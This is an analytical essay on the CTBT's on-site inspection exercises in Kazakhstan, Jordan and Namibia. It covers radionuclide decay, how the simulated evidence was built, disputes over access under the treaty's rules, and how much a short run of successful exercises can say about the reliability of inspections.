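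Purtschert calls argon-37 a "definitive and unambiguous indicator" of an underground nuclear explosion. His claim has some support, since the samples he had analysed from near nuclear power plants showed no significant increase in the gas. Xenon is more likely to have another source, because reactors and medical isotope plants release it. But Purtschert's description fits only argon-37 readings well above what the local ground produces naturally, which varies with the rock. In a limestone quarry like the one in Jordan, inspectors would want to compare their samples with gas from similar limestone elsewhere.

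Inspectors also have to sample carefully. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Subsurface Noble Gas Sampling Manual* recommends methods that draw as much gas as possible from the cavity or chimney and as little as possible of the argon-37 near the surface and the xenon in the air.

### How fast the radioactivity fades

The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of it decays. If N₀ is the original amount and T is the half-life, the amount left after a time t is:

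N = N₀ × 2^(−t/T)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so 25 days is 4.77 half-lives. Two to the power of −4.77 is about 0.037, which means that 3.7 per cent of the xenon remains. The same calculation for the treaty's three main time limits gives:

| Days after the explosion | Iodine-131 (half-life 8.02 days) | Xenon-133 (5.24 days) | Argon-37 (35 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 3.7% | 61% |
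| 60 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 30% |
| 130 | 0.001% | 0.000003% | 8% |

These figures are slightly optimistic for the inspectors, because the treaty counts its 25, 60 and 130 days from the Executive Council's approval. In the Jordanian scenario, the Council approved the inspection six days after the explosion, and by then more than half of the xenon-133 had decayed.

Inspectors may take samples from the start, but they have to know where to take them. If they need a month to find the right quarry, they will have to rely mainly on argon-37 unless the explosion released a lot of xenon. Whether an instrument would still detect either gas depends not only on the percentages but also on how much gas reached the surface.

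But fast decay also helps inspectors date an explosion. The CTBTO describes significant levels of these gases in the soil as the best evidence that an explosion happened very recently. Xenon-133 found today cannot be left over from a test in the 1980s, whereas caesium-137, with a half-life of about 30 years, easily could be.

A shortened exercise gives the players less time to search, but the evidence they are looking for is fresher. Fieldwork in Jordan ended 37 days after the fictional explosion. A real inspection that used its ordinary 60 days could have continued until day 66, by which time the amount of xenon-133 would have fallen by a further factor of about 46.

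They could not work for all of that time. In an account published by CTBTO (2015), team leader Gregor Malich noted strict limits on working hours at the support centre and a weekly pause in fieldwork on Fridays, which he found invaluable for getting the base in order. Real xenon would have lost about an eighth of its activity during each Friday pause.

### Working backwards from a plausible bomb

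Gordon MacLeod of the CTBTO said the designers of the Jordan exercise began by asking what a real test would look like in the monitoring network's data. They then worked backwards to the conditions on the ground.

The exercise planners first had to decide whether the fictional state had carried out a nuclear explosion (Bowyer, 2015, *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris*). For Jordan, they chose an explosion equal to between 500 and 2,000 tonnes of TNT (*Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). An explosion of that size is at or above the monitoring network's present detection threshold, so the exercise rehearsed a test that the network should detect rather than a much smaller one that is harder to identify from afar.

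The explosion's size, its depth and the type of rock constrain much of the simulated evidence. The designers modelled a seismic signal, which Labak and colleagues say the inspectors received as the reason for their search. The monitoring stations also needed to detect some xenon, but in a pattern that Maridia, the accused state, could plausibly blame on a medical isotope plant. The designers also had to work out what would remain at the site when the inspectors arrived.

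The traces must also be consistent with one another. Some of the xenon from an explosion forms as iodine decays, for example, so a scriptwriter cannot choose the two amounts independently. *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty revisited* (2018) used the Jordanian scenario to examine this relationship between particles and gases.

Ward Hawkins, who chaired the design group, told Mackby that the exercise had to be realistic and coherent, but also had to keep the inspectors motivated and let them narrow their search in a logical order. These aims can conflict, because a state hiding a real test would not arrange its clues in a helpful order and might leave so few that the inspectors spent weeks finding nothing.

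### Real, planted and invented

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Old test cavities and boreholes, Soviet contamination, small blasts set off by local people | Mountains and canyons, natural radioactivity, buildings, farms and military sites | Uranium-rich ground, traces of mining |
| Planted | Vehicles, a tent, scraped ground, a new cover on a borehole | Pipes and borehole casings, altered ground, three chemical explosions, radioactive sources, gas added to samples | Objects and other physical evidence, but no nuclear material |
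| Invented | The original tremor, the laboratory results for samples | The original tremor, the xenon at the monitoring stations | The radioactive traces of a bomb |

The real features gave the inspectors many false leads that the designers had not planned. In Jordan they took aerial photographs of dozens of installations that seemed worth investigating, and some turned out to be chicken coops, as Coxhead recalled in the magazine that carried Malich's account.

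Planted objects test whether inspectors notice them and understand what they might mean. The designers of the exercise in Jordan exposed fresh ground and brought in material from elsewhere to test multispectral imaging, which compares the light that surfaces reflect at different wavelengths. This was a fair test of the sensors because the ground had really changed, even though a nuclear explosion hadn't caused the changes.

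The three chemical explosions in Jordan are harder to assess. Mackby reports that the designers set them off to create seismic signals, but does not say whether they were among the four local events the inspectors recorded. If the blasts stood in for aftershocks, a seismologist who correctly identified one as an explosion would have contradicted the exercise scenario, which treated it as an aftershock.

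### Why Kazakhstan needed invented results

The old test site at Semipalatinsk was a good place to measure real cavities, but its radioactivity caused problems. Arms Control Today reported that the Kazakh hosts refused to allow soil sampling on grounds of safety and security, possibly with the backing of Russians who had once run the site. They allowed the inspectors to collect air samples but not to analyse them. The magazine did not explain the security concern, but debris from a nuclear test can reveal something about the bomb's design to foreign experts with laboratory equipment.

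The control team would have needed to invent some results even with full permission to sample. The last Soviet test there was in 1989, almost 200 argon-37 half-lives before the exercise, so none of its argon-37 could have remained. Similarly, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, searched for several fission products at the site of an old Nevada test called Diluted Waters and could identify only caesium-137. An old test site can therefore provide a real cavity, but not the short-lived radioactivity of a recent explosion.

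The invented results did not always fit the real measurements. A gamma detector at Semipalatinsk showed the true background radiation wherever an inspector carried it, and an invented laboratory result had to be consistent with that background, the date, the local rock and every other result from the same area. If the inspectors took a sample somewhere unexpected, the control team had to produce a suitable number at short notice. A careless number could lead the inspectors to the wrong place, or reveal that they had reached a spot that was important in the script.

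### Cobalt for iodine, and gas from Texas

The designers of the Jordan exercise wanted the instruments to measure some real radioactivity. Bowyer writes that the most realistic method might have been to produce the debris in a reactor and spread it on and below the ground. The designers instead used sealed sources and contained gases, which were safer for the participants and would leave no loose contamination on the land Jordan had lent.

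The organisers simulated iodine on the ground with ten cobalt-60 sources, each with an activity of 40 million decays per second (Milbrath, 2015, *Design and Implementation of Buried Sources for the 2014 Integrated Field Exercise*). They buried the sources near the point directly above the fictional explosion whenever a field team was due nearby, and dug them up the same day.

The sources let inspectors practise finding unusual radiation with real instruments, but cobalt is an imperfect substitute for iodine. Its gamma rays have different energies, so a detector that measures energy would have identified cobalt, and the control team presumably had to tell the inspectors to treat it as iodine. Cobalt-60 also has a half-life of more than five years, so it barely weakened during the 23 days of fieldwork, while real iodine-131 would have lost about 86 per cent of its activity. The inspectors were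 slow to find the "iodine", and the same delay with real iodine would have left a much weaker signal. The ten buried sources also produced a different pattern of radiation from the uneven fallout that Burnett and Milbrath described.

*Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise* used model data and real data from Jordan to compare two ways of looking for particles. Measuring soil samples in a laboratory was more sensitive than measuring radiation on the spot, and the study recommended it for an inspection. But laboratory analysis was slow in Jordan, and on-the-spot measurements may still be the better way to decide which soil to collect.

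The gases were more realistic. Biegalski, Tipping and Klingberg (2016), in *Preparation of radioxenon and radioargon mixed sources for IFE14*, describe how they made xenon-131m, xenon-133 and argon-37 at a research reactor at the University of Texas at Austin. They aimed to mix the gases in the proportions the fictional explosion would have produced. The gases decay at different rates, so their proportions give a clue to when the explosion took place and help distinguish it from other sources of the gases.

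The control team added these gases to the soil-gas samples, so the field laboratory measured real radioactivity and could have missed or misidentified it. Those errors would have been impossible if the team had simply given the laboratory a written reading. But the gas had not travelled up through the rock, so the control team had to choose the right samples to add it to. In Namibia, the organisers used no nuclear material, as Floyd told Chernenko. This spared them the trouble of handling sources but left no artificial radioactivity for the instruments to detect.

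### Why nobody has rehearsed drilling

Drilling may be the only way to prove that a well-contained explosion was nuclear. Malich explained in Physics Today's *The search for an underground nuclear test* that if nothing leaks, inspectors might not find any radioactive trace without drilling hundreds of metres down into the cavity. Drilling could also recover long-lived substances such as caesium-137 after the xenon and most of the argon have gone.

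Drilling was too expensive for the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, and it is also risky. At a 2015 conference, Walter Dekin of Lawrence Livermore called it "potentially the most dangerous operation in an on-site inspection", according to the CTBTO. In his talk, *Understanding the Challenges of OSI Drilling to Safely Recover Relevant Radiological Samples*, he stressed that the Commission must still be ready to drill when the treaty enters into force.

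A drill crew could encounter poisonous hydrogen sulphide, flammable gases or high-pressure fluids, as well as radioactive material. *Drilling to Obtain Radionuclide Samples* (2015) points out that industry rarely does this kind of drilling, and that countries that once tested bombs will have lost much of the skill and equipment. The Commission would have to find an experienced crew and adapt an ordinary rig.

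A full rehearsal of drilling would also need a cavity left by a nuclear explosion. The Jordanian site had none, so drilling there could have trained the crew but not produced a radioactive sample. Semipalatinsk has plenty, but Kazakhstan had refused to let inspectors collect soil and was unlikely to let them drill into a cavity. The tracer experiment in Nevada shows that a government may let researchers use an old test cavity, but a full rehearsal would require a government to let an international team bring up the remains of its bombs. A cheaper first step would be to practise on an uncontaminated site, where the crew could learn to assemble the rig, hit a small target deep underground and handle a dummy sample as if it were radioactive.

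## How were disputes over access rehearsed?

The players could argue over where the treaty's wording allowed inspectors to go, so the control team did not have to invent these disputes, though it did have to invent or plant most of the evidence of a bomb. In Kazakhstan, a dispute over a patch of steppe two kilometres square almost ended the inspection about a week early.

### What each side can insist on

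Article IV of the treaty obliges the inspected state to give inspectors access within the inspection area, let them use their equipment there, and not impede their movements (CTBTO, 2023). But the state only has to grant access for establishing facts relevant to the inspection, and it may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect national security and unrelated confidential information. It may also take into account its constitution's rules on property and searches, which could give it another reason to refuse access.

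The inspectors decide how to run the search, within the mandate and any limits the inspected state has properly set. They must consider the state's suggestions but don't have to follow them. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors and examine every photograph, measurement and sample. A dispute about one part of the inspection must not delay the rest.

A state may also restrict radiation measurements and sample analysis to showing whether relevant substances are present. Under a strict reading of this rule, inspectors could lose a useful clue to the date of an explosion, because a yes-or-no answer does not reveal the proportions of the gases. The state may limit a flight's altitude, number of passes, hovering time and number of inspectors on board. It may ban flights over a sensitive site only in exceptional cases and with a reasonable justification.

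The most detailed rules concern restricted-access sites, the small areas that a state may close:

- No site may be larger than four square kilometres, and together they may not exceed 50.
- The sites must be at least 20 metres apart, with clear boundaries that inspectors can reach.
- The state must show the team leader a site's boundaries no later than when the team asks to go there.
- Inspectors may install equipment and work right up to the boundary, and from there they may look at everything in the open.
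- Before asking to go inside, inspectors must make every reasonable effort to do the work from outside. If they credibly show that this is impossible, the state must admit some of them for specific tasks, on terms that the two sides negotiate. It may cover sensitive objects first.

The Protocol does not limit the number of sites. A state could declare twelve of the maximum size and another half as large, closing five per cent of a full-sized inspection area. Mackby writes that by the second phase inspectors should be concentrating on places roughly the size of a football pitch. More than 500 pitches would fit into a single four-square-kilometre site, so a state that knew where its bomb had gone off could easily close the whole area inspectors needed to examine. No point in a square site of that size is more than a kilometre from the boundary, so seismometers at the edge could still pick up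 small tremors inside, but gas escaping in the middle might never reach a sampler at the edge.

### "Take it or leave it!"

Arcania had kept part of the inspection area closed since 1 September 2008, saying the ground was unsafe because unexploded ordnance was being cleared from an old firing range. Because Arcania cited safety, the size limits on restricted-access sites did not apply. The Protocol requires inspectors to respect the state's safety rules and does not limit how much land the state can close under them.

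The area also lay in a no-fly zone, but the inspectors negotiated flights over it. Johnson reported on 10 September that Arcania had allowed flights with gamma detectors, on condition that nobody brought a camera or binoculars. There was also talk of putting blinds over the helicopter's windows. The seismic group planned three extra stations near the closed areas. "We had no visual or physical access to this area," its leader, Peter Labak, told CTBTO.

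On 15 September, the day after the second phase began, Arcania announced that the clearance was over and opened the zone. At the same time, it declared a restricted-access site inside the zone measuring two by two kilometres, the maximum size. At the daily meeting with the inspectors, John Walker, who led Arcania's side, gave national security as the reason.

He then added limits outside the site. According to Arms Control Today, inspectors could enter only the northern part of the newly opened zone, had to use certain routes, and faced a 500-metre limit along three of the site's four boundaries. This could mean that they had to stay at least 500 metres away or that they could go no more than 500 metres out. If they had to stay away, Arcania was in effect closing at least 7.5 square kilometres, nearly twice what the Protocol allows for one site.

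Wang Jun, the inspectors' leader, accepted the restricted site but not the additional limits. He argued that the inspected state had no right to decide where inspectors went outside that site, and accused Arcania of violating the treaty. Walker said he had strict orders from Arcania's Department of Defense and that the terms were not negotiable. Wang rejected them and announced that his team would pack up the next day.

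A real team leader could not end an inspection so abruptly. At that stage, the team may recommend termination to the Executive Council, and the recommendation takes effect unless two-thirds of the members (34 states) vote against it within 72 hours. The Council would probably have let Wang end the inspection, but leaving might also have suited Arcania, because the Council would have received a description of the access Arcania had refused but no measurements from the area itself.

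That evening Wang discussed the stalemate with the simulated Director-General by teleconference. He then met Walker privately and proposed another flight over the restricted site, with gamma-radiation equipment on board, and Walker agreed.

### What the flight was worth

The inspectors gained a measurement they could not have demanded, because the Protocol requires the state's consent for extra flights and for using gamma equipment on them. They also stayed in the country. Arcania denied them access on the ground and conceded very little, because its secret was a planned test, and an unused borehole and a trailer do not give off the radiation of a nuclear explosion.

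In one respect, managed access worked as the negotiators intended. The treaty does not forbid preparations for an explosion, and the instruments let the team look for signs of an explosion without exposing such preparations. But Wang's team did not know what Arcania was hiding and could conclude little from finding no radioactivity, because a well-contained explosion may leave none at the surface.

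Arcania had also gained two weeks by citing unexploded ordnance. In that time, about 84 per cent of any xenon-133 under the closed ground would have decayed. A guilty state could use a safety closure the same way, and inspectors would struggle to prove the danger was invented.

The compromise did not settle the legal question. Wang had a strong case, because the Protocol lets inspectors work up to the boundary of a restricted site and the treaty forbids the state from impeding their movements. But Walker could have pointed out that the state may take protective measures "throughout the inspection area", that the Protocol's list of such measures gives only examples, and that the state makes the final decision on access. Arms Control Today does not report that either man conceded, or that Arcania withdrew its limits outside the site.

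The treaty gives no one the power to settle an access dispute on the spot. The Director-General can advise the team and talk to the state, but cannot order the state to grant access. Under Article VI, the parties to a dispute over interpretation can use consultation, the treaty's own bodies or, if both sides agree, the International Court of Justice. A court case would be unlikely to finish within an inspection's 130-day limit.

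Walker's insistence on collecting the soil sample himself on 21 September was just as debatable. The Protocol gives inspectors the right to collect samples, but that right is subject to managed access.

### A broken hinge in Jordan

The quarrel in Jordan began at the hillside where a locked door had made the inspectors suspect a tunnel. One of them was taking a swipe sample from a pipe when its cap came off in his hand. According to Mackby, the inspector should have asked before swiping anything. Maridia's senior representative said that his government expected an explanation and would bar the team from the site if it happened again. He also hinted that the inspector might have to leave. The inspector replied that the hinge had been broken and that he was as surprised as anyone.

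The Protocol's rules on sampling do not require separate permission for each sample, so this requirement presumably came from the exercise's provisional manual or from an agreement between the two sides. In a real inspection, such a rule could give the inspected state another chance to object.

The incident came at a convenient moment for Maridia, because the team wanted to bring in its two large soil-gas machines the next day. The Maridian representative said that permission for such equipment usually took three weeks, but the second phase of the exercise lasted only 13 days. Maridia ended up delaying the machines by a few days, which mattered but still allowed the exercise to reach its conclusion.

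Maridia cited security risks and declared a restricted-access site at the quarry soon after it noticed the inspectors' interest. The Protocol allows such a late declaration. The team still obtained gas samples from the polygon, though Mackby does not say whether they came from inside the restricted site.

### Who may read the findings, and what inspectors must give back

States have reason to worry about what inspectors write down. The Director-General must send the inspection report to every party to the treaty, so a secret accidentally included in it could reach about 180 governments.

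In the Kazakhstan exercise, there was an argument over whether Arcania, the inspected state, could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. The treaty gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on draft inspection reports and identify unrelated information that should stay within the secretariat. It does not explicitly count a progress report as an inspection report, but it mentions both in the same paragraph on distribution, which supports Arcania. However, the state sends its comments to the Director-General, so on a literal reading Arcania could ask to comment once the draft had reached Vienna, but not to hold it back in the camp.

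This matters because the inspectors have a 25-day deadline, and allowing 48 hours for comments would leave them at most 23 days to search and write. Arcania reviewed the report before the team handed it over on 12 September, according to CTBTO's account of the first phase.

The rules for the end of an inspection are clearer. The two sides review the preliminary findings together within 24 hours, and the state's representative signs to confirm having noted them. Wang told CTBTO that the signature did not commit Arcania to "accepting or rejecting anything".

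Information outside the mandate is harder to deal with. Inspectors must not seek or record anything clearly unrelated to the inspection, and must return any material that later proves irrelevant. A rock or a roll of film is easy to return, but returning a digital file achieves little if copies remain. The players in Kazakhstan also disagreed over how much to delete when a field mission collected something it should not have.

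The Protocol lets the inspected state keep any photographs, or parts of them, that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, and have them placed under joint seal in its own territory. The inspectors' visual surveys produced more than 400 photographs, and Arcania occasionally insisted on removing one from the log as irrelevant or harmful to its security.

The Protocol has no equivalent rule for other measurements. If one stray reading meant deleting a whole mission's data, a state could in principle steer inspectors past something secret and then demand the deletion. A joint seal would be better, because it would preserve the evidence while the two sides argued.

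The Commission has done less to rehearse its own handling of secrets. According to Sweeney, the staff tested confidentiality only in a very simplified form in the launch exercise of April 2012, with a single level of secrecy. A real inspection would probably need more than one level, since a helicopter's route and a photograph of a military radar do not need the same protection.

### Script and improvisation

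Planners distinguish between "injects", events that the control team introduces, and "free play", in which participants make and act on their own decisions. Sweeney describes both in the build-up exercises of 2012. The planners drew up a timeline of injects and expected responses. In one inject, journalists ambushed the inspectors.

The disputes over access combined scripted events with free play. In Kazakhstan, Arcania's secret was part of the scenario, and CTBTO describes the no-fly zones and areas of restricted access as "in keeping with the scenario". Walker's limits outside the restricted site could have been scripted or improvised, since either the scriptwriters or Walker could have made up orders from an imaginary Department of Defense. Wang's threat to pack up looks like free play, because few planners would script an early end to an exercise that had taken three years to prepare.

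The arguments about the progress report and surplus data arose when the players tried to apply the treaty and the test manual to a working inspection. The broken hinge seems to have been an accident that Maridia's players exploited. Arcania's players had similarly exploited the inspectors' faulty packing lists in 2008.

### Playing a state with something to lose

The players took their roles seriously. In the Kazakh camp, the two sides had separate zones and ate at different times. The Arcanians composed a national anthem, which the inspectors reluctantly sang at a joint barbecue.

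But the people playing Arcania had no weapons programme to protect, and no government would punish their country for what the inspectors found. Both sides also had an interest in keeping the exercise going, which may help explain why they compromised so quickly on 15 September. The plan to cover the helicopter windows was not carried out, partly because everyone expected a bumpy ride, a concern that would probably have mattered less to a government hiding a test site.

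Maridia's team was also short-staffed. Many of its players had several jobs, and Mackby notes that a real state would have had a larger team. A larger staff could accompany more field teams and examine more data, and would probably find more to object to.

Players can also be more obstructive than a real government. An innocent state might want to clear its name quickly, whereas Walker's role was to obstruct the inspectors. In both exercises, the restricted site that caused the most trouble was also where the state had something to hide. Real governments have many secrets unrelated to nuclear tests, so inspectors trained on these scenarios could come to read too much into being refused access.

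The organisers answer that the players are there to test the rules. Walker told CTBTO that inspectors needed "a very difficult task" so that the organisers could test the procedures and improve the manual. CTBTO's post-exercise brochure adds that the role-play tested negotiating skills. Neither Walker nor the brochure claims that the players showed how a real government would behave. As a test of the rules, the argument of 15 September was useful because it exposed a conflict between two parts of them before a real state could exploit it.

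Resolving that conflict is up to the member states, and they have been slow to settle such questions. When they discussed the draft manual after IFE08, the Iranian delegation said nothing was final until the conference of the treaty's parties approved it, according to an American diplomatic cable that Scoop published.

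## What does a simulated inspection prove?

After the exercise in Kazakhstan, team leader Wang Jun told Arms Control Today that he had "full confidence that these inspection techniques would work". Lassina Zerbo went further after the one in Jordan, saying the Commission had "mastered all components of the verification regime", according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). In a paper CTBTO published in May 2026, research fellows see "compelling evidence" in both exercises that inspections are reliable. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported that the Namibian exercise "will prove" whether the Commission can deliver when needed.

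Statements like these combine several claims, which the exercises support to different degrees. The exercises are good evidence that much of the equipment works in the field, and weaker evidence that the parts of an inspection work together and that a team can follow the procedures. They offer little evidence that inspectors would find a hidden test, and almost none about whether the prospect of an inspection deters cheating or whether a real government would let the inspectors in.

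### Equipment, teamwork and procedure

An instrument's reading is good evidence only if the thing it measured was real. By that standard, the best results from the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan came from the seismometers, which located unplanned local blasts, and the geophysical instruments, which responded to the effects of Soviet bombs. In Jordan, the field laboratory identified real xenon and argon, although the control team had put them in the samples. Wang's confidence was therefore reasonable for aerial magnetic mapping, which produced very good results over the old test site, but not for the laboratory analysis of samples, because the control team made up the 2008 results.

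Only a full exercise can test whether the parts work together, and the evidence on this is mixed. Both teams completed an inspection using many techniques at once, but data moved too slowly for each group to make full use of what the others had found. Gordon MacLeod told IPS that Kazakhstan had been "only a test drive around the block" and that Jordan was the Autobahn. That fairly describes the increase in difficulty, though the organisers had chosen the conditions in Jordan.

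Both teams worked under provisional procedural rules for weeks, and the gaps they found are evidence that they took the rules seriously. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, observed that the 2008 exercise did not follow the timeline of a real inspection. Neither did the later ones, so no full exercise has tested the six-day deployment to an unexpected country, which is probably the procedure most likely to fail without practice.

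### Would inspectors find a hidden test?

The best-known expert judgement on this comes from the same American study, whose committee sent some members to Vienna to see the Commission's work. The committee concluded that an inspection would have "a high likelihood" of detecting evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tonnes of TNT, provided that someone had located the event precisely enough in advance and nobody hindered the inspectors.

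The committee based its reasoning mainly on what nuclear explosions do to the ground, and much less on the exercise in Kazakhstan. Testers find it hard to keep all the radioactive gas underground. For an explosion of 1,000 tonnes, the committee thought inspectors would probably detect the gas at the surface if they arrived within 150 days, or even later with better instruments. For explosions between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, it expected some combination of significant aftershocks, disturbed ground, abandoned equipment and escaped radioactivity. Much below 100 tonnes, it thought an inspection would probably be ineffective without other help, such as a human source.

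The condition about location can be hard to meet. The National Research Council estimated that inspectors would need to know the site to within a few kilometres to find seeping gas, and to within about 100 metres to drill. The monitoring network can provide a good location for a large explosion. For an explosion between 100 tonnes and the network's present threshold of about 500 tonnes, an inspection could still find the evidence, but the network might not locate the site. Inspectors would then depend on a nearby station happening to detect the explosion, or on a government's own intelligence.

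The only successful search for a simulated explosion in a full exercise with a published outcome was in Jordan, where the fictional explosion was five to twenty times the committee's lower limit, and so at the easier end of the range. A cheating state would presumably aim for the harder end, since the National Research Council found that a state determined to avoid detection would test at a level it believed the monitors would probably miss.

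The committee was not very worried about hindrance. It suggested that a guilty state might help the inspectors by closing sites, because the closed areas "may provide a map" of where to sample. Inspectors could still work within about a kilometre of the explosion, which the committee thought close enough to sample gas, use geophysical instruments and drill at a slant. This argument is reasonable if a state closes one site, but weaker if it closes a dozen, most of them around ordinary military secrets, and nobody has rehearsed that case. It also leaves out delay, such as Arcania's two-week safety closure in the 2008 exercise.

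American sceptics of the treaty made a different complaint. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) records their discussion of the study at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Paul Robinson, who had directed Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had reviewed a draft of the study. He objected that it spent too long on cheating at known test sites. He argued that a cheat would avoid the most closely watched places, and that a large country would use some remote region instead. His objection applies to the exercise in Kazakhstan, where the inspectors knew they were on an old test site, but has less force against the one in Jordan, where nobody had ever tested a nuclear weapon.

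Robinson also said that states could carry out very small nuclear experiments in rooms the size of an apartment, with hardly any radioactive material. Inspectors searching 1,000 square kilometres would have almost no chance of finding one. The committee did not really disagree, and for explosions of up to about one tonne it recommended that countries open their test sites to one another's instruments. In an American trial of the idea, seismometers about a kilometre away easily detected an experiment with a few kilograms of explosive, and other sensors were in place to check that no radioactivity escaped.

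The two sides mainly disagreed about how much such small experiments matter. Robinson had told the Senate in 1999, before it rejected the treaty, that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it alone gave them up. The committee thought the experiments would have limited value for the United States and some benefit for Russia, but were unlikely to give Russia new strategic capabilities beyond its past testing experience. No field exercise could settle that disagreement, because it is about weapons design.

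### What a short run of successes can show

Suppose every exercise has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. A cautious statistician asks how low p could be before such a run became too surprising to believe, and usually draws the line at a 5 per cent chance. That gives the equation pⁿ = 0.05, so the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is:

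p = 0.05^(1/n)

An inspectorate that succeeded only 37 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The 5 per cent bound is the lowest success rate that a single success cannot rule out, not an estimate of how often inspections work. To show in the same way that they work at least 90 per cent of the time, the Commission would need 29 successes in a row. It has held three full exercises in 18 years, and at that pace the 29th would take place in about 2260.

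Even the figure for three is generous, because the exercises did not all test the same ability. In Kazakhstan there had been no explosion, so the exercise tested whether inspectors would avoid a false accusation. In Jordan there had been one, so the exercise tested whether they would find it. A team could be good at one of these and bad at the other, just as a smoke alarm that never goes off gives no false alarms but misses every fire. Each ability has only one published result, so the lower bound for each is 5 per cent. Namibia will add a result for one of them at most.

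The calculation also makes assumptions that the exercises don't satisfy. It treats the chance of success as constant, but that chance has presumably changed, since the Commission bought better equipment and learned from its mistakes. It requires success to be defined before the exercise starts, and the members had never agreed on what "ready" meant. Most importantly, it assumes that the exercises resemble real inspections, and running more of them would not make that true. Twenty-nine successes with a willing host and a site chosen to suit the instruments would show 90 per cent reliability under those conditions, but not how the team would do against a government that wanted it to fail.

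The calculation ignores everything else known about nuclear explosions. One can include that knowledge by starting from a prior belief about p and updating it. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, one success would raise the lower bound to 22 per cent and three would raise it to 47 per cent. Someone who knew how often past underground tests had leaked gas could reasonably start out much more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the physics rather than the exercises. The American committee reached its "high likelihood" judgement in 2012, after a single full exercise that contained no explosion.

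The monitoring network has been tested much harder than inspections have, because North Korea's nuclear tests gave it real explosions to detect. The National Research Council called the one in 2006 "an excellent real world test" of seismic methods. The results were also unscripted. A monitoring station in Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, but, unexpectedly, nobody reported any after the larger test in 2009. Inspectors have never had a recent nuclear explosion to investigate, so Zerbo's claim in 2014 that inspections had reached "the same high level" as the network was hard to justify. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had found that inspections lagged behind the network, despite significant progress since 2008.

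Some parts of an inspection could quickly be tested enough times to show how reliable they are. The laboratory teams in Jordan analysed three to five samples a day, so they could analyse 29 in six to ten days. If the control team mixed samples containing the right gases with blanks and misleading ones, and told nobody which were which, a perfect score would support a claim of 90 per cent reliability for that laboratory and that kind of sample. This test would cost far less than another full exercise. Seismologists could run a similar one with recordings of real aftershocks and mine blasts.

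### Why failures teach more

A single failure proves that a fault exists, but one successful exercise shows very little about how often inspections succeed. If a fault affects a fraction f of inspections, the chance of seeing it at least once in n exercises is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Three exercises therefore have an 88 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects half of all inspections, but only a 27 per cent chance of revealing one that affects a tenth.

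A few exercises are likely to reveal common problems but not rare ones. The generator failures in Kazakhstan and the instrument breakdowns in Jordan fit this pattern, since they are easy to explain afterwards but planners had not prevented them. Floyd told Chernenko from Namibia that nobody can foresee everything by planning only on paper.

This also gives the organisers a reason to make exercises harder. If the team in Namibia easily found the right spot, that would be good publicity, but the Commission would learn less than from a search that went wrong for a reason it could identify. However, member states pay for the exercises and may be reluctant to pay for one that fails.

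### Objections to the method

Because the host has volunteered, a simulated inspection provides no evidence about whether a government would obey if a vote forced 40 inspectors on it. The usual reply to this criticism is that players take the part of a difficult government, and that a real host can be difficult too, as Kazakhstan was over soil samples. That reply works for the rules on access, which the players tested hard, but a government that invited 200 experts to its desert had already agreed to the inspection.

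The exercises are also short. Charles Carrigan, who played an official of Maridia, the fictional inspected state in Jordan, complained to Mackby that the team had many techniques and little time to use them. A short exercise makes the search harder than it would be for a real team with 60 days, but it also gives the radioactive evidence less time to decay. If the American committee's figure of 150 days is correct, that decay matters less for a large, leaky explosion than for a small or well-contained one.

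Much of the evidence in an exercise is invented, and no exercise will contain a real bomb. The best way to address this is to test each step where the real thing is available: cavities at an old test site, gas seepage in a tracer experiment, and radioactive gases in a laboratory. The whole sequence from explosion to finding remains untested, and both exercises had trouble with the transitions between steps.

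Another problem with planted evidence is that people who know the scenario may unintentionally give inspectors hints. Mackby writes that the control team in Jordan knew the scenario in advance, and that one of its members went out with each group of inspectors to keep the group within it. A companion who knows where the simulated explosion took place might, for example, look more alert at the right site. There is no evidence that this happened. Medical researchers avoid the same risk by making sure that those who deal with patients don't know who received the drug. The Commission could similarly send companions who know only the safety rules and the limits of the day's work.

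Another fair objection is that the Commission evaluates its own exercises, and its leaders have tended to announce success before the evaluators report. The evaluation team in Kazakhstan did, however, include independent Americans at a time when their government was boycotting the work. The evaluators' findings go to a committee where sceptical states have seats, and some of the faults have become public. Mohammad Hassan Daryaei, a former Iranian diplomat who observed the exercise in Jordan, told Mackby he was "amazed by the level of maturity" of the inspection system. His praise carries more weight than the Commission's own because Iran has not ratified the treaty, but it is still an impression. The Commission could answer the objection better by publishing its criteria for success before an exercise and the full evaluation afterwards.

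Finally, no exercise has tested how states would vote on an inspection request or react to the findings. The organisers in Jordan did not supply a tally for the imaginary Executive Council's vote. It is reasonable to reply that field exercises are for inspectors, but that means they are not evidence that the treaty as a whole would work.

### Deterrence and the doubts of the sceptics

Some experts doubt that 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would ever approve an inspection. The National Research Council acknowledged this in a footnote and responded with the conclusion of a 2002 study. According to that study, the possibility of an inspection may deter a state from testing even if none ever happens, and inspections give an innocent state a way to clear its name. The committee agreed, but it assessed only what inspectors could find if they were allowed in, so its "high likelihood" applies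 only to inspections that have been approved.

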